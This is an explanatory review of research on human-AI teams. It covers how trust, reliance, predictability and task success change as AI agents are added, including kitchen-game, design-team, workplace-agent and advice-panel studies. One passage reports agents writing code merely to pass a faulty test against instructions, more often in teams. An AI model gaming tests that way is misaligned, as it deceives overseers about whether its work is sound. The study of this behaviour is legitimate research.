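# How trust, reliance and perceived predictability change as AI teammates are added to a shared task

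## Trust, reliance, predictability and success in teams of people and AI agents

A human-agent team is a group of at least one person and at least one AI agent working on a shared task. The agent is an AI teammate when it takes its own actions towards a goal it shares with the person. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes the features of a team from research on human groups: common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. *Understanding Human–Multi-Agent Team Formation for Creative Work* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term human–multi-agent team for at least one human and two or more autonomous agents with shared goals. According to that paper, most earlier research paired one human with one agent. Much less is known about how people's feelings and the team's results change as more agents are added.

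In *MindAgent* (2023), 12 people played a cooking game in which orders keep arriving and expire if nobody fills them. Each person played alone and with one, two and three agents directed by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in random order. Each also played with agents that picked their moves at random. A player can watch a single agent and guess its next move, but with three agents may find it harder to tell who will take the next pan, and may feel more helped or less needed. The game's score would cover only how many orders the team filled and how many it let expire, not these perceptions.

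Teams with agents succeeded more often than people alone. Success tended to rise from one agent to three, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Players depended on the agents more as more agents were added, but their ratings of trust, predictability and helpfulness showed no difference. With only 12 players, this is weak evidence that the ratings stayed the same. One model directed all the agents, so a third agent gave the team more capacity to act but did not add a decision-maker.

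### Terms and typical measures

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure how people feel about AI teammates. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in the expert-reviewed HRI Scale Database, lists the 19 items of Körber's questionnaire, which covers both trust and predictability. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) includes an item on helpfulness from a game in which people delivered soups with a partner.

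| Term | Meaning | Typical item or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The attitude that an agent will help reach the goal when the outcome is uncertain | "I trust the system" (Körber) |
| Reliance | Acting on an agent's output or leaving work to it | How often a person changes an answer to match the AI's, or what share of the cooking steps a player leaves to the agents |
| Perceived dependence | How far a person says they need the agents to complete the task | An illustrative item: "I needed the agents to keep up with the orders" |
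| Perceived predictability | How well a person feels able to foresee what an agent will do next | "The system reacts unpredictably", scored in reverse (Körber) |
| Perceived helpfulness | A person's rating of how much the agents assisted | "My partner contributed to the successful delivery of the soups" |
| Perceived productivity | A person's rating of how much the team got done | An illustrative item: "We got more done than I would have alone" |
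| Task success | The team's result on a measure that does not depend on the person's opinion | Orders completed, divided by orders completed plus orders failed |

Even the score in the last row depends on the experimenter's choices. In *MindAgent*, GPT-4 also ran the kitchen without a human player, on the same level that the 12 people played. At the fastest pace, two agents filled 10 of 26 orders and four agents filled 16 of 27. At the slowest pace, both teams filled every order, so a test at that pace alone would have shown no difference between two agents and four.

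The questionnaire measures of trust, reliance and predictability also overlap. Körber's trust subscale, as described in *TailCue* (2025), a study of automated vehicles, includes the item "I can rely on the system", which measures an opinion rather than whether the person actually relies on the system. Two of the four items on his predictability subscale are about whether the person understood what was happening, which is easier than predicting what will happen next. One of the eight items on a trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues, as adapted in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), is about how predictable the system's outputs are, so trust and predictability will rise and fall together on that scale partly by construction.

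Dependability and dependence are confused in a similar way. *MindAgent* labelled its rating "perceived dependability" but reported that players *depended* on the agents more. Dependability is a quality of the agent, whereas dependence is a state of the person relying on it. The 12-item trust scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 covers the first with the item "The system is dependable". A player with too many orders can depend heavily on three agents even if they are clumsy.

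The trust scales themselves are open to criticism. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) gives the Jian scale 46% of the points on a checklist of sound scale construction, and Körber's questionnaire 62%. The Jian scale's developers tested single words but published full statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

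*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes what a person feels from what a person does, and much of the later work rests on this distinction. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They place trust in a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. For example, a player who sees an agent deliver two soups might conclude that it knows the recipe (belief), come to feel that it will help (trust), plan to leave it the next soup (intention), and then either do so or not (reliance).

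Circumstances can prevent trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option.

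Adding agents to a team can increase a player's reliance on them, and perhaps the player's perceived dependence, without any change in trust. If the work in the kitchen divides evenly, a player with one agent leaves half of the steps to it, and a player with three agents leaves three quarters to them.

What people report about an AI system is only loosely connected to how they use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's self-reported reliance on one AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who reported relying on the system more tended to follow it more, but the ratings alone would have predicted individual behaviour poorly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise cites earlier findings that people may accept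 AI advice despite reservations about the system. Older studies need particular care because, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), many of them defined or measured trust as reliance or compliance.

More trust is not always better. Calibrated trust is high where an agent is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours and run aground. In an example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

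They also describe specificity, which is how far a person's trust attaches to a particular part of a system. This matters more with several agents, because a player may trust the agent at the stove but not the one carrying plates, and a single rating of "the system" will hide the difference.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Reliance helps the team only when the agent is right. People over-rely on an agent when they follow it though it is wrong, and under-rely when they reject it though it is right. Common behavioural measures cannot distinguish these errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Both rates are calculated without checking whether the advice was correct. Weight of advice, a measure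 for numerical estimates, has the same limitation. Campagner et al. (2026) give its formula as the distance a person moves from their first estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 0.75, whatever the true number is.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that take correctness into account. The person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and answers again.

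- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to a correct AI, out of all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps a correct answer against a wrong AI, out of all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Reliance is counted only when the person and the AI start with different answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when they start with the same answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or kept to their own judgment.

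Ana and Ben, two invented people, each disagree with an AI on 20 questions that have two possible answers. The AI is right on 12 of them and the person is right on the other 8. Ana and Ben each switch to the AI's answer 15 times.

| Person | Switches to a correct AI | Keeps a correct answer | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 11 of 20 |
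| Ben | 11 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 15 of 20 |
| Someone who always switches | 12 of 12 | 0 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 12 of 20 |
| Someone who never switches | 0 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 8 of 20 |

Counting switches would not distinguish Ana from Ben. But Ana switches to the AI's answer three times in four whether it is right or wrong, so she is not telling good advice from bad, and she would have done slightly better by always following its advice. Ben can sometimes tell the difference. He gets more answers right than either he or the AI would have alone, which Schemmer and colleagues require for reliance to be appropriate.

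Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows why the two figures need to be read together. About 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier that was right on half of the selected reviews. Without explanations, people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer in 29.59% of cases, and people who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice in 71.87%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems generous, because people mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. They gave up a correct answer in 28.13% of cases, so they switched to bad advice almost as often as to good.

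A second group also saw which words had influenced the classifier. They switched to the AI's answer when it was correct more often than the first group did, in 38.87% of cases, though the difference was borderline statistically significant. Both groups kept their own correct answers about equally often. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the explanations and 4.4 with them, so the change in behaviour could not have been detected from trust ratings alone.

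### Teammate, judge and supervisor

These measures suit tasks where a person already has an answer and an AI offers another. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that the human can make a prediction for each case and consults the AI's recommendation before deciding. In the kitchen, the person usually has no first answer to revise. Whether a measure fits and a finding carries over therefore depends on the person's role.

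A **teammate** acts alongside the agents, as the player in the kitchen does. A **judge** receives advice but makes the decision alone; in an advice panel, the judge receives opinions from several AIs. A **supervisor** assigns work to the agents and checks their results. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) uses a classification that also separates managing from advising, since a manager has authority over the work and an adviser has none over the person advised. Across 53 papers, Hughes and Habli found five distinct kinds of team that were all called human-AI teams, and they question whether results from one kind apply to another. Their examples include a person and a facial-recognition system controlling entry to a building, and two people and an AI taking reconnaissance photographs from the air.

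The effect of adding an agent depends on the person's role. A judge gets another opinion on the same question. If the opinions agree, the judge may conform, which means moving their answer towards the group's, either because the group seems right or because disagreeing is uncomfortable. In a kitchen, two agents that choose the same stove get in each other's way. A supervisor has more work to check, and one person can follow only a limited number of agents.

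Predictability also matters more to a teammate than to a judge, because a teammate has to plan around moves that the agents have not made yet. A judge sees the advice before anything happens and can manage with a poor mental model of what an agent can do and how it will behave. For this reason, the National Academies consider reliance and compliance reasonable measures where roles are fixed and narrow, but want measures of cooperation for real teamwork. They also note that the model of trust they present, which is built on one person and one automated agent, does not cover groups of three or more.

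Roles can also change during a single study. Lim and colleagues had 12 professional designers assemble teams of AI agents and develop ideas with them over three rounds. The designers first let the agents work largely on their own, but ended up directing them after finding that the agents got stuck in unproductive loops. Ratings from the last round of such a study would come from people who had become supervisors.

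There are three views of what happens as AI teammates are added. The first is that each new agent makes the team harder to predict. The second is that people rely more on agents that agree with each other. The third is that the number of agents matters less than their reliability and behavior. The views differ on whether perceived predictability falls when the team grows but its reliability stays the same, whether agreement increases reliance even when the agents are wrong, and whether the number of agents still has any effect when they are equally good.

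## The case that each added agent makes the team harder to predict

A person needs a mental model of an AI teammate to plan around it. A player in the kitchen might learn that one agent always walks to the nearest free stove and drops whatever it is doing when a new order arrives. If a second agent has different habits, the player needs a second model. The player must also predict how the agents will affect each other, since the first agent will no longer go to the nearest stove if the second is already standing there. Someone who knows both agents well from working with each alone could still be surprised by how they behave together.

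The number of these relationships grows faster than the number of agents. A team of one person and *n* agents has *n* links between the person and an agent, and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of agents that can affect each other. When a team grows from three agents to five, the person has two more agents to learn, but the number of pairs rises from 3 to 10.

A surprise from at least one agent also becomes more likely as the team grows, even if each agent stays as predictable as before. Suppose each agent does what the person expects 90% of the time, independently of the others. Three agents will then all act as expected 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, and five agents 59% of the time. The person would have to rethink about four steps in ten with five agents, up from one in ten with one agent.

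| AI teammates | Links between the person and an agent | Pairs of agents | Chance that all agents act as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 81% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 66% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 59% |

Some people who build such teams have also noticed that more agents mean more possible pathways through a task. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built tools made of several generative AI agents and used them at work. Naik and colleagues describe the resulting growth in management problems as exponential.

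Each added agent could make a team harder to predict by increasing the number of routes that work can take. If each agent can hand its work to any other, four hand-offs from a given starting agent can follow 16 routes among three agents (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) and 256 among five (4 × 4 × 4 × 4). The number of routes also grows exponentially with the number of hand-offs, so a long exchange among a few agents may be harder to predict than a short one among many.

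The person may see little of what passes between the agents. One interviewee described how one agent's error could feed into another's work and grow. Others had seen agents get stuck in loops, which could continue until someone noticed. Several wanted to see the exchanges, and one suggested a group chat or a diagram of how information flows. These are the impressions of 13 people at one company, whose tools were prototypes or for internal use, and nobody compared larger teams with smaller ones.

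### What the two calculations assume

The pair count can be too high, because some agents may not affect each other and the person may not need to keep track of every pair. Five agents that pass work down a line have 4 links between them instead of 10, and five agents that each report only to the person may have none. One of the Microsoft interviewees compared agents to very small software functions, each with one input and a "very predictable output". But the count also leaves out effects among three or more agents, such as when a new agent changes how two others share a stove.

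The compounding example depends on three assumptions. The first is that the agents' surprises are independent. Agents that run on the same language model may go wrong at the same moments, and in the *MindAgent* kitchen one model directed all of them. Without independence, the 59% chance that all five agents act as expected could be anywhere from 50%, if no two ever surprised the person at once, to 90%, the same as for a single agent, if all five always did so together.

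The example also assumes that the person needs every agent to behave as expected. A player who is waiting for soup may not care what the agent with the plates is doing. Questionnaire ratings also depend on what the player considers. With five agents, the share of individual moves that surprise the player is still 10%, but the share of moments with at least one surprise rises to 41%. A player rating Körber's item "The system reacts unpredictably" could use either share. Two players with the same experience could therefore reasonably give different answers, and a player who goes by individual moves would report no change as the team grew.

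Finally, each agent in the example stays at 90% however many others join it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested whether AI agents behave the same way in teams as they do alone. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, and the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test. Working alone, 7% of agents broke this rule. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% broke it in the first round, before they had any record of their teammates' work.

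A further experiment traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, rather than to being in a team. When single agents received the same sentence, they broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases. A person who had learned to predict an agent by watching it work alone could therefore mispredict it in a team with different instructions. If joining a team lowered each agent's chance of acting as expected from 90% to 85%, five agents would all act as expected only 44% of the time.

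### Designers who built their own teams

Lim and colleagues let 12 designers from IT companies, who had used AI agents before, choose how many agents to work with. The session lasted about three hours and ran on CrafTeam, a web application made for the study. In each of three rounds, the designers formed a team, developed ideas with it for 15 minutes, and then reviewed a log of what each member had done.

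The designers could adjust five features of the team:

- **Size:** three to six members including the designer, so two to five agents.
- **Structure:** which members could contact each other, and whether as equals or as superior and subordinate.
- **Roles:** whether a member could generate ideas, evaluate them, give feedback or make requests.
- **Composition:** each agent's persona, such as its occupation, skills and personality.
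- **Shared mental model:** a written description of the task and the team, which the agents used as guidelines.

Lim and colleagues set the upper limit partly to prevent cognitive overload, so the study excluded the teams that might have been hardest to follow. Within that limit, the designers started with an average of four agents, cut back to about three, and then added some again.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
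|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents | 4.00 | 3.08 | 3.75 |
| Average number of agents allowed to give feedback | 3.83 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Feedback conversations started by agents, all teams | 113 | 50 | 84 |
| Feedback conversations started by the designer, average | 1.50 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| Teams with a single layer of leadership, out of 12 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Ideas produced, all teams | 151 | 146 | 154 |

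Most of the designers had hoped that the agents would generate and improve ideas with little help. The agents did produce all but 7 of the 451 ideas, but their exchanges with each other kept returning to similar concepts. One designer said that the AI leader gave feedback "without actually deciding anything", so the team felt as if it was going in circles. Lim and colleagues attribute these loops to the agents' lack of preferences and their inability to make the value judgments that creative work needs.

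The logs support that explanation. The agents' ratings of ideas averaged about 5.4 out of 7 in every round, with little variation between ideas. The designers' ratings averaged 3.12 in the first round and varied much more. If nearly every idea gets the same good rating, the ratings give nobody a reason to drop one idea and develop another. The agents also asked other members for feedback 21 times and for an evaluation 12 times, but for a new idea only once. The designers asked for new ideas 49 times.

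Putting an agent in charge did not solve the problem. One designer expected the AI leader to pass a request on to the other agents and give each a suitable task, but it did neither. Most designers therefore took charge themselves, and by the last round eight of the 12 teams had a single layer of leadership, usually with the designer as the only leader.

Controlling the agents directly was also hard work. A designer with three agents had to check an agent's earlier work whenever it asked for feedback, then do the same for the next. The agents moved faster than the designer could read and respond, so the designer was limited by attention as well as by the ability to predict the agents. Some designers found control easier after giving each agent a single role. One explained that it was hard to track what each agent had done when the agents had more freedom.

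These results give some evidence that activity grows faster than the number of agents. Between the first and second rounds, the average team shrank by about a quarter, while the number of feedback conversations started by agents fell by more than half. But the designers had also nearly halved the number of agents allowed to give feedback, which could explain the fall by itself. In the last round, the designers added agents again while taking more control, and by then they also had more practice. This counts against the idea that the number of agents was the main problem.

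The agents may even have been too predictable. They often produced overlapping ideas, and one designer compared the team to running three copies of GPT in parallel. Several designers gave agents more varied personas to widen the range of ideas, and one suggested adding an extreme member, "something like a virus", to make the outcomes less expected. A person could foresee that such a team will keep repeating similar ideas, yet struggle to keep up with what each agent is doing. Lim and colleagues collected no ratings of predictability and did not measure the quality of the ideas independently. They therefore provide stronger evidence that agents' exchanges take effort to follow and steer than that each added agent makes a team less predictable.

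### One agent among many people

A team can be hard to predict with only one agent in it. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Team Agent, an AI agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. It took part in team chats and shared documents, where it could answer questions, file bug reports, schedule meetings and send people private messages. It did some of this on request and some on its own initiative. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026.

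The agent's uneven abilities made it hard for people to form a mental model of it, because its successes gave them little idea of where it would fail. Someone who sees a human colleague do a difficult job well can usually assume the colleague will manage an easier one. One interviewee said the agent did some things very well and others very badly, and that people rarely combine such extremes. An agent might be great at debugging, for example, and still get social norms wrong. Another interviewee said Team Agent had found a fault in a way no human would have tried, but had also cluttered documents with mistaken comments. In a third team, it tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs.

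Several people also found the agent opaque. One interviewee, who called it a "black box", described telling it to respond less often. The agent agreed, but the interviewee could not see what had changed in its memory. This makes it hard to tell how long the instruction will last or which situations it will cover.

The agent also changed how people behaved towards each other. One of its tasks was to coach people on how they communicated, and it privately messaged some of them about their tone. One interviewee said that having it in the chat "feels like big brother", and another felt a need to be positive all the time to avoid complaints from it. Some people moved to private chats without the agent to discuss sensitive matters such as hiring or to keep a sense of autonomy. One interviewee suspected that the whole team was using its chat less, but Qadri and colleagues did not measure chat activity.

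Requests for help also went unanswered, because when the agent responded to a message, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the problem and stayed silent. Counting pairs of agents misses this kind of disruption. A team of nine people and one agent has no agent pairs, but it has 36 pairs of people, and the agent can affect what happens in any of them. The agent may also receive conflicting instructions. One interviewee compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do.

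Each team had its own copy of Team Agent, so the interviews provide no evidence of what a second or third agent would have changed. Another copy might have made the team only slightly harder to predict if people could apply what they had learned about the first, or much harder if the two had started answering each other in the chat. The interviews do challenge the assumption that a team with one agent is easy to predict. A person who can predict an agent's actions 90% of the time may already be doing well.

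The sample also limits what we can conclude from these accounts. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with positive and negative views, so the number of complaints is weak evidence of how common such complaints are among users. Eight of the 17 participants had used the agent for a month or less and may still have been learning how it behaved.

### Dealing with many agents as one

In *A Systematic Literature Review on Human-Agent Teaming with Insights into Multi-Agent Interactions*, Yu, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared findings on teams of different compositions and concluded that teams with several agents were better at allocating tasks, managing workload and coping with high-stakes conditions, while trust "remains an area for improvement". The workload advantage would be surprising if every added agent were much harder to follow than the last. Perhaps the agents take away more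 work than they create.

Their conclusion about trust fits the first view better, but only loosely. Trust can need improvement without falling each time a team gains an agent, and people may distrust agents for making mistakes, regardless of how many agents are on the team. The conclusion about task allocation also needs some caution, because *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 articles published between 2004 and 2021, described research on that subject in human-agent teams as sparse. According to the review, many problems with dividing work between people and agents appear only in real operations, and simulations cannot predict them.

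The main objection to the first view is that a person may not need a separate model of each agent. A player could treat three agents as "the kitchen crew" and learn what the crew does. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on directing swarms of robots, makes the same point about commands. The operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, and more slowly when one command can direct several. In both cases, effort grows more slowly than the number of pairs.

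The way a team divides responsibility can matter more than the number of links between people and agents. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics* describes an experiment by Gao in which several people either shared responsibility for all the agents or each looked after their own group of agents. Sharing responsibility creates more links, but people rated their workload as lower when they shared, and performance did not differ significantly.

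A person can also deal with one contact agent while the others stay out of sight. One of the Microsoft interviewees compared this to a business in which the front office talks to the customer and the back office does the rest. In *One Agent Too Many*, Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this arrangement with four voice assistants (Amazon Alexa, Google Assistant, Houndify and Ford's Adasa). In one setup, participants asked a question and a program sent it to all four assistants, then played back the answer that best matched the question. In the other, participants chose which assistant to ask.

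| | One contact | Participant chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Average usability score, out of 100 | 86 | 56 |
| Questions answered correctly | 71% | 57% |

All 19 participants used both versions, and both versions had the same four assistants, so the difference came from how people dealt with the assistants and not from how many there were. One participant found it hard to choose without knowing what each assistant could do, a difficulty expected under the first view. None of the participants knew Adasa before the study, and only one knew Houndify.

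The single contact also gave more correct answers, which probably accounts for part of its higher usability score. Participants used it first, so they may have judged the second version against it. More importantly, Clarke and colleagues used separate questions rather than a shared task. The assistants never influenced one another, and participants did not need to predict what any of them would do next. The results are good evidence that people dislike choosing between unfamiliar agents, but much weaker evidence about working alongside several agents that act at once.

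In a real team, a contact agent can hide the other agents without making their work more reliable. If a task needs five hidden agents to do what the person expects, and each independently does so 90% of the time, the result will come out as expected only 59% of the time unless the contact agent catches the errors. The person has fewer agents to watch but may not know which agent caused a problem. This is why the people Naik and colleagues interviewed wanted to trace how agents influenced each other, even though some interviewees thought of the agents as a single team.

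The contact also must be able to coordinate the other agents. The AI leaders in CrafTeam were meant to do this but mostly failed, so the designers went back to dealing with each agent directly. They still looked for ways to address the whole group. Some put instructions for every agent into the shared mental model, such as a request to focus on internet-connected devices, and wanted to be able to change these instructions while the team was working. Better tools for instructing the whole group could have made a larger team easier to direct without changing the agents themselves.

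Having one agent act as the contact for the others is least useful when the person and the agents share a workspace. In the kitchen, a player could give every order to one agent and let it instruct the other two, but all three would still be carrying pans and standing at stoves, and the player would still have to guess where each was about to go.

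## The case that agents who agree draw more reliance

When several agents give the same answer, a person may go along with it because the group seems right (informational influence) or because disagreeing is uncomfortable (normative influence).

People sometimes follow a human group even when it is plainly wrong. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people compare the lengths of lines after everyone else in the group had given the same wrong answer, and about a third of their answers followed the group. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, note that the effect was strongest with three people in the majority and weakened when even one person sided with the participant. If people react to AI agents the same way, they will rely more on agents that agree. Whether the extra reliance helps them depends on how often the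 agents agree on a wrong answer.

### How much evidence agreement provides

Suppose three advisers each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%), for a total of 78%. A majority of five such advisers is right 84% of the time. But if all the advisers make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many advisers there are.

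Real agents probably fall in between. The middle column of the table describes advisers who all repeat one answer on a random half of the questions and answer independently on the rest.

| | Independent errors | Identical on half the questions | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three is right | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| Majority of five is right | 84% | 77% | 70% |
| Three advisers are right when they all agree | 93% | 76% | 70% |
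| Five advisers are right when they all agree | 99% | 74% | 70% |

Relying more on agents that agree makes sense only to the extent that their errors are independent. In the middle column, agreement among five advisers is slightly weaker evidence than agreement among three. Five independent advisers rarely all agree, so when five do agree, they are probably repeating each other. People may therefore be right to find complete agreement suspicious.

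With independent advisers, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin of the vote, not the size of the panel. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, a 3–2 majority is also right 70% of the time, because two of the three votes cancel the two against. A 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time, the same as a unanimous panel of three.

Agents lose some of their independence when they talk to each other before answering. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues) reports more than 2,500 simulated debates on contentious topics, in which initially neutral language-model agents tended to side with the larger group or with more intelligent agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models or create new ones,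 and that these effects do not change in proportion to the number of agents. Neither study involved human participants, but both results mean that a person who sees five agents agree after a discussion may have little more evidence than one agent would provide.

### Group size and changes of opinion

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 94 people discuss with one, three or five AI agents whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. The agents supported the participant's view on one issue and opposed it on the other. Everyone heard the same scripted arguments in the same order, whether from one agent or from several taking turns. GPT-4 supplied only short replies to what the participant wrote.

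Participants rated their views on a 6-point scale before and after the discussions. When the agents opposed them, people who talked to three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' position, while people who talked to one moved an average of 0.16 points away from it. The number of agents made a difference on only one issue when each was analysed separately.

Five opposing agents did not change people's minds significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted five opponents because they felt their freedom to choose was threatened. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure resistance directly, and with groups of about 30 people it could easily have missed a real effect. When the agents supported the participant, views became more extreme by 0.25 points with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. Only the difference between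 three and five was statistically significant, so this result does not show a steady rise with the number of agents either.

What people reported about the discussions rose more steadily with the number of agents, except for how convincing they found the arguments:

| Share of participants who | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
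| Said opposing agents had changed their opinion at least a little | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| Found the opposing agents' arguments convincing | 32% | 27% | 36% |

These percentages come from few people. Only one participant felt pressure from a single agent, and six felt it from five agents. Age may explain part of the increase, because the five-agent group was about seven years younger on average than the other two, and its younger members tended to report more normative influence on one of the issues. The AI host that ran the discussion may also have contributed. One participant briefly felt "like an outsider" when told that the other agents all agreed.

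The number of agents can also affect people's opinions on matters of taste. In *The More, the Stronger* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), people discussed two paintings with either one agent or five, and their opinions shifted significantly more towards the agents' view with five. The experiment didn't test three agents, so it is unclear whether influence keeps rising up to five or levels off earlier. The researchers also found signs that the effect may depend on people's prior beliefs and on whether the agents' comments seem authentic.

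Neither experiment can show overreliance, because nobody can be objectively wrong about whether a painting is good, and the social issues have no agreed answer. Someone who changes their mind after hearing five agents may have been manipulated or may have reconsidered the question.

### Panel size when answers are right or wrong

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested advice panels on questions with known answers. Their 348 participants were online workers who did the tasks in Japanese. Of these, 260 took part in the comparison of panels with one, three and five AIs. The other 88 received advice from three AIs with human names and faces.

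Each participant judged 50 cases in one of three tasks. They predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They gave an answer, read each AI's advice in turn, and answered again.

Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by checking features such as age or occupation one at a time. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%). GPT-4o then wrote a short explanation based on the three features that most influenced the tree's prediction. The advice therefore read like a language model's, although a much simpler model had made the prediction.

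Three advisers helped people slightly more than one adviser did on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. Both differences were statistically significant but amount to only about two more correct answers out of 50. Panel size had no significant effect on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

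The gain was smaller than the 8 points that a majority of three independent advisers would provide. The trees' errors probably overlapped, since all the trees for a task came from one set of 500 training cases. People also did not always follow the majority.

Reliance did not rise steadily with panel size. When people first disagreed with the majority of the panel, they switched to its answer about as often in each group:

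| Task | One adviser | Three advisers | Five advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 64% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| Dating | 43% | 45% | 40% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But individuals varied widely, and each group had only about 30 people. By a rough calculation, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so a third adviser might still increase reliance somewhat. Panel size also had no significant effect on how often people switched to correct advice or kept their own correct answer.

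People did not find larger panels significantly more useful. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether the AI had helped them organise their thoughts. On the income task, average ratings were 4.1 out of 6 with one adviser and 4.6 with three or five. On the dating task, they were 4.0 with one adviser, 3.4 with three and 3.7 with five. One participant in the dating task said the three AIs sometimes disagreed, "and it confused me".

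The only questionnaire item that changed significantly was about autonomy, or how far people felt they had made the decision on their own initiative. On the income task, the average was 3.9 out of 6 with one adviser, 3.1 with three and 4.2 with five. Tsuchiya and Baba interpret this as a move from autonomy to reliance and back. But they compared ten items in each of three tasks, and 30 comparisons would be expected to produce one or two significant results by chance. On the dating task, the average was also lowest with three advisers, but not significantly so, and on the reoffending task it hardly changed. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that three advisers make people feel less in control.

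### The effect of unanimity

Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect than panel size. The table shows how often people who first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer, for each split among the advisers.

| Advisers for and against the majority's answer | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
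| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People switched only 2 to 11 percentage points more often when all five advisers agreed than when all three did. But when one of three advisers disagreed with the other two, people switched 28 to 40 points less often than when all three agreed. The number of advisers cannot explain this drop, because it was three both times. Some of the drop may come from differences between the cases, since the advisers tended to agree where they were more accurate, and Tsuchiya and Baba did not control which cases produced a split.

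People also seemed to give unanimity more weight than the evidence justified. If the advisers were independent, a 3–2 majority would be as reliable as a single adviser, but people in every task switched to the majority's answer less often than to the single adviser's. They also switched less often to a 4–1 majority than to a 3–0 majority, though the two would be equally reliable. Reading a dissenting explanation may make it easier to imagine that the majority is wrong.

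On the income task, people followed unanimous panels too readily. When they first disagreed with three unanimous advisers, they switched 84% of the time but ended up with the right answer only 57% of the time. They must therefore have switched to a wrong answer in at least 27% of these cases, so the panel was right in at most 73%.

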